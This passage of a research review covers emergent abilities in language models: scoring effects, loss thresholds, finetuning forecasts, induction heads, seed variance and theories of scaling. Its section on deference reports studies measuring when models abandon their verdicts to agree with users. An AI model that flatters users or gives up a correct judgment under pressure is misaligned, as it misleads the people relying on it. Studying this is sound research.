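Wei, Tay and colleagues had already made part of this argument in their 2022 survey. They examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters scored close to the floor. On all six, the loss on the correct answers kept falling as the models grew, so models could be improving even when their scores stayed flat.

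They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, for three reasons. On the three tasks where the model writes an answer, the loss began to improve faster at the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Jumps in score also appeared under metrics that give partial credit. Multiple-choice tasks showed jumps too, although the model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right on them.

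The partial-credit argument is the weakest of these, because two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, share much of the problem they were supposed to avoid. Both compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words and then takes a root, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a version of ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

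An abrupt change in the loss is harder to attribute to the choice of metric. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies to the "mirage" argument with a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Even the loss on this task has a large kink that would be hard to predict from the smaller models, so a smooth curve on one task does not guarantee a smooth curve on another.

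Wei also defends exact matching as the right measure for many purposes. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for a score that gives 37 credit for being close. This is a good reason to keep reporting exact matches, but it doesn't show whether the underlying ability appeared suddenly, because a model can change gradually and still suddenly become more useful to its users.

The more important disagreement is about whether researchers can use a smooth measure to forecast when the exact-match score will rise. Wei argues that this would make the measure valuable, but knew of no substantial evidence at the time that it was possible. Researchers could not predict some abilities even from models trained with half the compute, whereas OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

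### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer returned to this problem with another team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step in five model families and 12 tests. The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. It then proceeds as follows:

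1. Convert the logarithm into a probability.
2. Divide that by the total probability of the options on offer, which gives the correct option's share.
3. Award a point if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, the team measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the starting figure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The first step did not change rank correlations. After the second step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the third step lowered that share further. The other tests followed a similar pattern.

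A model's score on a multiple-choice question also depends on how it spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model earns the point, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it earns nothing. The correct option has the same probability in both cases, so knowing how that probability grows with scale is not enough to predict the score.

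Larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct and the wrong options, since all of them are plausible things to write. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel this variation, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

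This helps explain why, on the 2022 survey's three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at about the size where scores rose. It also limits how far the 2023 paper's advice to prefer continuous metrics can help. The Brier score is continuous but also depends on the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that using it did not restore the connection with compute. They suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but leave open whether this can be done accurately.

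### Ability against pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, examined the same jumps by plotting test results against pretraining loss instead of parameters or compute. The 2022 survey had included one such plot for MMLU, but loss and compute were so closely related in its models that the plot looked like the one against compute.

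Du and colleagues separated them by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on very different amounts of text. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same architecture. The three main ones had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens.

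Models with the same loss got about the same results, whatever their size. When the team plotted those results against compute, the models followed separate curves on most tasks. Loss was therefore a better guide than compute to a model's abilities, and a small model with a lot of training could be as able as a large one with less.

On eight of the 12 test sets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, results improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems). On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues suspect that these four sets are harder. The reading test, like MMLU, used multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, so the format alone probably does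 not explain the threshold.

Continuous scoring did not remove the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval. The average probability of the correct option stayed at chance level, then started to rise at around the same loss as the ordinary score.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not a gain in ability. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that is always certain of A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore mean that a model has merely become less overconfident.

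Du and colleagues applied this to the LaMDA results and calculated that only the largest model had beaten guessing on the four re-scored tasks. The calculation is uncertain because they had to infer how the published scores were scaled. The general point is still sound, and it makes the LaMDA re-scoring much weaker evidence. It does not affect the arithmetic re-scoring, which did not use the Brier score.

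A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size for any fixed amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for loss, which in simpler notation is

loss = E + A / parameters^a + B / tokens^b

where E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from a set of training runs. More text shrinks only the last term. A small model can make up for its size with longer training until the first two terms alone keep it above the threshold. After that, it needs more parameters, better data or a different design.

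The 2.2 figure applies only to the models in that experiment, because loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it. Pythia, a family of open models, reached losses below 1.9 on its own training text, but its largest model did no better than chance on MMLU.

The content of the training data matters as well as the amount. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary of *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025), models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer. Changing the data can therefore change what a model can do at a given loss.

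Even so, an earlier 2025 study by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Lourie and colleagues write that carefully chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but do not eliminate it. They also found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to their training settings, so some poor results at small sizes may come from poorly tuned settings.

### Preparing every model for the task

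A base model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the prompt may fail to bring it out. Giving every model some training on the task before testing it can reduce this uncertainty. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) did this with OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

They used MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense called CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are acceptable English. With only examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or very near chance on all four throughout its training, while the two larger models were above chance by the end of theirs. Further training on a task, or finetuning, allowed weaker models to score above chance, and more finetuning data extended this to still weaker models. At a given pretraining loss, the effect was about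 the same for all three sizes.

A finetuned model can gain a little without learning the task. On GSM8K, for instance, always giving the most common answer in the training set earns 2.6%. Snell and colleagues therefore looked for the point where scores began to climb as the loss fell. They described each curve as flat up to a threshold and then straight:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Here E is the threshold, B is the score before it and A is the slope after it. They then described how the threshold moves with the number of finetuning examples, D:

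E = k × log(D)^α + C

The other letters are constants estimated from the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted loss at which a model without finetuning will start to succeed.

The team estimated the constants from the 3-billion-parameter model alone and used the larger models to check the predictions. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the observed loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could have predicted the threshold. On MMLU, the first model to pass the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the most heavily trained model needed for a successful prediction. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

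This partly answers Wei's challenge, since weak models did contain information about a jump that had not yet happened. But the method predicted only over a short range of compute. It was also less reliable than its best results suggest, as one prediction for GSM8K failed even though an earlier one had succeeded. OpenAI predicted across a thousandfold difference in compute, but for abilities that its small models had already begun to show.

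Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them from a prompt. The team predicted that LLaMA 2 would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model of that size exists to test the prediction.

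In the same study, Snell and colleagues examined the effect of data directly by comparing two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their pretraining text. They measured both versions' loss on a separate set of web text, chosen independently of either training mixture. The second version rose above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the first, and so at an earlier stage of learning.

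Size comparisons usually ignore how much of each model family's training text resembles the standard tests. Finetuning also addresses this difference. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on such text from training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating. It proposes finetuning every model on the same task-related data before comparing them. With more of this training, the apparent emergence gradually disappeared.

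Neither experiment establishes which abilities the small models already had. Finetuning might bring out an existing ability or help a new one form, and Snell and colleagues say they cannot tell which. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants a small model to do a particular task. A few hundred examples were often enough to move the threshold, so a failure with an ordinary prompt is poor evidence that a model is too small.

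### Which jumps remain

The case for a scoring effect is strongest for arithmetic scored by exact match, where the same outputs show steady progress under another measure. The effect may also apply to GSM8K, because a model has to get several steps of a word problem right to reach the final answer. Du and colleagues did not test the GSM8K threshold with a continuous score.

The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval are better supported, because they remained when Du and colleagues scored the probability of the correct option. Snell and colleagues also found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained under a probability-based score. The model size at which these thresholds appear varies with the amount and content of the pretraining text, and with training on the task.

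## Following training runs from start to finish

Most size comparisons test each model once, after training. Researchers can find out when an ability appears by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers saved partway through training. They can check whether the ability appears every time by repeating the run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the text.

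Following a training run requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and few developers publish them. One exception is the Pythia family of open models. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters once, after a batch of text. A Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved before the first step, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Repeating a run with different random seeds is expensive, so almost all the evidence about the effect of seeds comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

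### How induction heads work

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which processes text in a stack of layers. The layers contain attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Two heads in different layers can together continue a pattern that has occurred only once before. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, the two heads can help the model predict "Dursley".

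1. A head in a lower layer has added to each token some information about the token before it, so the first "Dursley" carries a trace of "Mrs".
2. A head in a higher layer compares the current token, "Mrs", with these traces and finds the match at "Dursley".
3. The higher head copies what it found, which makes "Dursley" more probable as the next token.

The higher head is an induction head. It applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it works on pairs the model never saw in training. The mechanism normally needs at least two layers because the higher head uses the output of the lower one.

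Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers throughout training. They measured in-context learning broadly, as how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A large difference means the model makes good use of the extra text.

In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

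The models' predictions changed in line with the mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could combine information about a token and the one before it within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the second, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

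They did not remove heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints per run for those models. Another change at the same time, such as learning to combine layers in general, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. The measure also does not test whether a model can learn a task from examples. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider note in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that other researchers attribute that kind of learning to a different set of heads.

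### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters to their analysis. They varied the batch size, meaning the number of text sequences in each training step, and the context size, meaning the number of tokens in each sequence. Together these two settings predicted when induction heads would form:

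training tokens needed ≈ 570,000 × batch size^0.63 × context size^0.38

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 820 million tokens but only 390 steps. The heads therefore form after fewer steps but more text when batches are larger. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve them, so when the heads form hardly depends on parameter count once a model has two layers.

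Most of the runs used a single seed, but the team repeated six combinations of settings with two more seeds and got similar timings. The formula also shows how easily researchers can miss an early change. The first checkpoint of the early OLMo models came after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads had probably already formed.

Induction heads form only when copying from earlier text helps the model predict the next token. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeated word pairs, the heads never formed. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how often the same token then followed it. When 10% of tokens were such repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. How often the same token followed had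 more than twice as much effect as how often the first token reappeared.

### The sudden learning of syntax

Models can also learn grammar suddenly. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, a Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some attention heads in a trained BERT specialise in grammatical relations. To predict "nests" in a phrase like "builds ugly nests", one head may draw on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly".

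With all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this fall, the heads abruptly began to link words to their grammatical partners. Scores on BLiMP, the test of grammatical sentence pairs, began to rise sharply only after that. Both changes remained when the team used continuous measures, so the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described does not explain them.

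To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. Penalising it throughout training prevented the jump in BLiMP scores. Rewarding it throughout made the model improve faster at first but end up worse. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers suggest that the pattern competes with other useful ways of predicting words.

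This is better evidence of cause than timing alone. But the penalty also discourages the model from using some of the most informative words in a sentence, and it raised the general loss as well as damaging grammar. BERT is not trained to continue text from left to right, so its schedule may not apply to models that are.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Three runs can be enough to show that an ability tends to emerge at about the same time, but not to measure how often it fails to emerge. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in seed and size. For one task, addition, they trained 200 seeds at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, with labels marking the position of each digit.

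At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster. This can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Most likely result of one run |
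|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a leap between medium and large, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount with each step up in size. Zhao and colleagues found real cases of this. In a counting task with the same data and training settings, one seed produced a sharp jump across sizes while another produced a nearly straight line.

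Some size thresholds remained. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly when models reached three layers, or two heads per layer in the experiment that varied width. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so with one run per size, the first success can come well above the minimum. The clusters persisted when the team replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

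Repeated pretraining would have taken too much compute for MMLU, so Zhao and colleagues started with trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around guessing level or better, as did all the 1.5-billion-parameter models at 10%. A score near zero is well below guessing, so these models were not giving valid answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning the answer format can succeed or fail by chance, but weaker evidence about knowledge. It also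 measures how models relearn a skill after damage, which may differ from how they first learn it.

In the third test, on grammar, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Two rules fitted the practice questions: moving the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Models with three layers scored around 70% and mostly followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had settled on the wrong rule.

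### Ten seeds at each size of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied checkpoints from ten seeds of each of five Pythia model sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In their main task, the prompt contained a string ending in 9, followed by the same string without the 9. They counted a model as having learned the task if it gave 9 the highest probability as the next token.

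All ten seeds had learned this by the end of training at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only some had at the smaller sizes. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied widely between seeds of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump was not caused by a strict pass mark.

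To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved the task with the one just before it. The test worked as follows:

1. Give the prompt to the later checkpoint and record the attention pattern of each head, meaning how much it draws on each token.
2. Give the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use the pattern recorded from the later one. Leave all the parameters as they were.
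3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Apply the patterns of the most effective heads together, up to 16 of them.

This recovered most of the improvement, and using more heads recovered more. Two of the heads had learned the pattern of an induction mechanism: one drew on the previous token, and the other found the token to copy. The earlier checkpoint therefore mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right places, and could already do the rest of the task.

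The team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. The two checkpoints are also usually only 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment brings the ability forward by a small part of the run. It is still more direct evidence than observing that attention and performance changed together.

Three more tasks showed the same pattern of random arrival. The simplest was completing a word that had occurred before, such as "attention" after "atten", which even small models learned early. Another was continuing a numbered list. The hardest was working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary, which most seeds had not learned at about 124 million parameters. In this task, an attention head that had drawn mainly on "John" switched to "Mary", the correct answer. These results fit theories in which a model learns many discrete skills at different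 times.

"All ten" refers to a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model could learn different prompts of the same task at different times. When they compared several repetition prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, they included only the seven of ten runs that had solved every prompt. The important heads overlapped between prompts far more than expected by chance, so a model seems to reuse part of the mechanism while learning separately when to apply it.

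### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on two artificial tasks in which they knew the pattern. In the first, the input is a row of S random bits, x, and the model must produce a second row:

output = A × x, keeping only whether each result is odd or even

A is a fixed table of zeros and ones that selects s of the input bits for each output bit. To predict an output bit, a model has to attend only to those s positions.

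With 8 input bits, models learned the task for every value of s. With 16, they struggled when each output depended on about half the inputs. With 32, they had almost always learned nothing after 10,000 steps, unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. When a model did learn, its loss fell suddenly each time it learned a row of A. The team then added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions. With this bonus, the models learned smoothly and almost at once, which confirms that the difficulty had been finding the positions.

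The second task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which the next value of each cell depends on that cell and its two neighbours. The pattern always involves the same three cells, but they are harder to find in a longer row. Models took longer to start learning as rows grew to 256 cells, and with 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus at the right positions, progress began after about 100 steps at every length.

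This seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads form after fewer steps when contexts are longer. They explain that a longer passage of real text also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens per step, which can outweigh the harder search. In the artificial tasks, the harder search has the larger effect.

More attention heads helped on both artificial tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This may be one reason larger language models succeed more often. But more layers helped only with the cellular automaton and made the first task harder, so parameter count only roughly predicts success, even on these artificial tasks. The Pythia tasks are simple and the models have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities emerge in the same way.

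### When models begin to defer to users

The largest study of instruction-related behaviour across checkpoints, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), measured whether models give way to a user's opinion. It tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. A typical prompt describes someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

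This gives two measures. Deference is how far the second verdict moves towards what the user said, on a scale where 0.5 is complete agreement. Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons the first verdict when the user disagrees than when the user makes a neutral remark. The neutral remark is an essential control because, late in pretraining, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the first verdict 46% of the time without pressure.

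The timing differed between three models:

- In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mixture. Deference rose over the same interval.
- In Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 through pretraining with no lasting trend. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at instruction tuning.
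- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, both behaviours were present at the first checkpoint tested and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints.

The training data offer a partial explanation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on the third model, lists instruction-following text among the pretraining data, although it makes up less than 1% of the released data by file size. But Apertus was also pretrained on instruction-style sources, and its capitulation stayed low. The OLMo-3 mixture gained mathematics, code and questions with answers at the same time as instructions, so we cannot tell which of them caused the rise. Isolating the effect of instructions would require an experiment that changed only their share of the data.

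A model can represent a trait internally well before it shows the trait in conversation. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had OLMo-3 7B checkpoints continue descriptions of characters with and without traits such as sycophancy. For each trait, they subtracted the model's average internal activity for characters without it from the average for characters with it. Adding this difference back made a model express the trait more strongly. Differences that had this effect appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked in the fully tuned model. Results were similar in Apertus. The ability to portray a flatterer therefore came long before the rise in capitulation.

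Deference to a user's opinion and instruction following are different behaviours, so a measure of one cannot replace a measure of the other. A model that repeats the user's opinion may still ignore a request for three bullet points, and a model that follows instructions well should keep its own verdict if the user asks for an independent judgment. The two behaviours may emerge at related times, because both require a model to respond to what the user has just written.

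### Direct measurements of instruction following

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, came closer to measuring instruction following itself. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and tuned each separately on tasks such as summarising and detecting paraphrases. They tested the tuned models with prompts in the format used for tuning, with a written instruction, or with only inputs and outputs.

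Early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt matched the tuning format, but later ones did about as well with a written instruction as with that format. Sun and Dredze concluded that tuning teaches a model how to lay out its response, while further pretraining improves its ability to follow instructions. However, every prompt also contained four solved examples, and a model could have worked out the task from those, so better use of examples may account for part of the improvement.

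*No Second Run* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger model, 801-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters. The model's developers tuned 23 checkpoints on the same small set of 6.3 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, science and code, with about 5% for instruction following. They gave the earlier checkpoints two passes through this data and the later ones only one, because the earlier ones followed instructions less well.

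Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion pretraining tokens, the untuned model's average score stayed near 61, while the score after tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Between 8.1 trillion and 11.5 trillion, the untuned score again changed little, while the tuned score rose from 70.5 to 72.9. The two scores come from different sets of tests, so only their trends are comparable. The developers did not repeat the tuning with other seeds, but the rise in tuned scores continued over several checkpoints. This suggests that pretraining can prepare a model for tuning in ways that tests of the untuned model miss, although the averages cover many skills besides following instructions.

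Neither study repeated pretraining with several seeds, so it is unknown whether the ability to follow instructions emerges as unpredictably as the ability to copy a string.

Checkpoints from within the tuning stage show a much faster change. *Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) tuned LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and tracked how often their output looked like a reply instead of a continuation of the prompt. This score rose early in tuning and then levelled off, while the content of the answers kept changing. It measures only the form of a reply, so a well-formed wrong answer scores as high as a well-formed correct one.

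*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) found that a small amount of instruction data was also enough to bring out instruction following in the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After that, scores on different coding tasks rose and fell between checkpoints. Models may now learn some of this before tuning, since *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that even a small share of instruction data in mid-training can improve how they handle complex requests.

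## Theories of why abilities appear with scale

A model's average loss usually falls smoothly, but individual abilities can appear between one checkpoint and the next. Theories of scale offer explanations for how both can happen and why larger models can do more. The theories differ in which abilities they tie to size, so they also suggest different ways to get an ability from a small model.

### Knowledge in discrete units

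Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact or a rule, such as how to continue a numbered list. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

1. A model has either learned a unit or it has not.
2. Models learn the most useful units first, so a larger model knows what a smaller one knows and some more besides.
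3. The usefulness of the units follows a power law. If we rank them from most to least used, the share of predictions that need the k-th unit is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

For simplicity, suppose also that each prediction needs only one unit, and that every unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A model that knows the first n units then loses out only on predictions that need a later one:

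remaining loss ∝ sum of k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α

The remaining loss excludes the part that no model could remove. With α = 0.5, n^−α falls tenfold, from 0.1 for a model with 100 units to 0.01 for one with 10,000. The share of predictions that need a unit the model lacks falls from about 8% to about 0.8%.

If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, the second model needs 100 times as many as the first. Its training text has to be 1,000 times as long, because a model learns a unit only if it appears in the text some minimum number of times, and the 10,000th unit is 1,000 times rarer than the 100th.

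With the same numbers, thousands of sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. When the first model learns its 101st unit, the loss drops suddenly on the predictions that need that unit, but these are only about 0.04% of the total, so the average loss barely changes.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned individual tasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it.

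The evidence from language is weaker. Across the Pythia models, loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. This fits the theory if several units contribute to one prediction, but that assumption makes the theory hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

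To look for the units themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would adjust its parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a number sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The margin of error was at least 0.2, so this is only a loose check of the theory.

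The most useful consequence for small models is that the ranking depends on the training text. A model with room for 100 units can't learn a skill that ranks 5,000th in web text. But if a developer trains the same model on text that needs only 100 units, including that one, the model can learn them all. It would then predict such text as well as a much larger model, but still fail on other text. In this theory, a model needs to be large to have broad abilities, but not to be competent in a narrow area, which is the theoretical case for simplified training text.

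### Difficulty and interference

The original theory orders units by usefulness alone, as though each were equally hard to learn. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty:

time to learn a unit ∝ difficulty, given the units already learned / frequency

Calculating x^8, for example, is easier for a network that has already learned to square a number. Part of the difficulty could also be finding the right attention pattern, which held back the Pythia models on simple copying tasks.

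In one experiment by Minniti and colleagues, networks learned artificial tasks built out of simpler tasks. When the complex tasks were 1.1 times as common as the simpler ones, the networks learned the simpler ones first. When the complex tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of the complex tasks first, without building on the simpler ones. The mixture of training data can therefore determine whether a network reuses a skill or learns a shortcut. Minniti and colleagues have not tested this on natural language, but *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that language models also tend to learn composite skills after their components.

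Additional parameters may also help in ways other than adding capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with artificial tasks inserted. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order of 100 tokens. The rarest version appeared about once in ten batches and the most common about 1,000 times per batch. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did.

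The proposed reason is interference, meaning that in a small model, updates from ordinary text undo the parameter changes from a rare example before the next one arrives. To test this, Huang and colleagues inserted a fixed number of examples in bunches, with longer gaps between them. Longer gaps made the models learn the task less well. Huang and colleagues also compared the direction of updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model, where it varied widely between batches, and almost exactly 0 in a 1-billion-parameter model.

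This explanation differs from the one offered for the 2021 instruction-tuning result, that tasks had used up the small models' capacity. In a simpler mathematical version of the experiment, the small networks could learn each task by itself but failed to learn the rare ones from a mixture. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more common may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. They did not test models trained on far more text than usual for their size, which is how developers now train small models.

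### Smooth loss without discrete units

Other theories derive the same smooth curves from different assumptions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, assume that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. When the overlap is strong, the loss is inversely proportional to the model's width for many different distributions of feature frequency. Four families of open models matched this prediction. Two other papers derive the curves without a list of skills. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses the growth of vocabulary and of unpredictability in longer texts, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two measurable properties of language.

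A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence for discrete units. The exact rate of improvement could distinguish the theories better. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original theory predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. It also treats parameters and data as separate limits, although in practice developers can trade one for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) corrects this with a formula in which parameters and data jointly limit the number of units.

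### Combinations of skills

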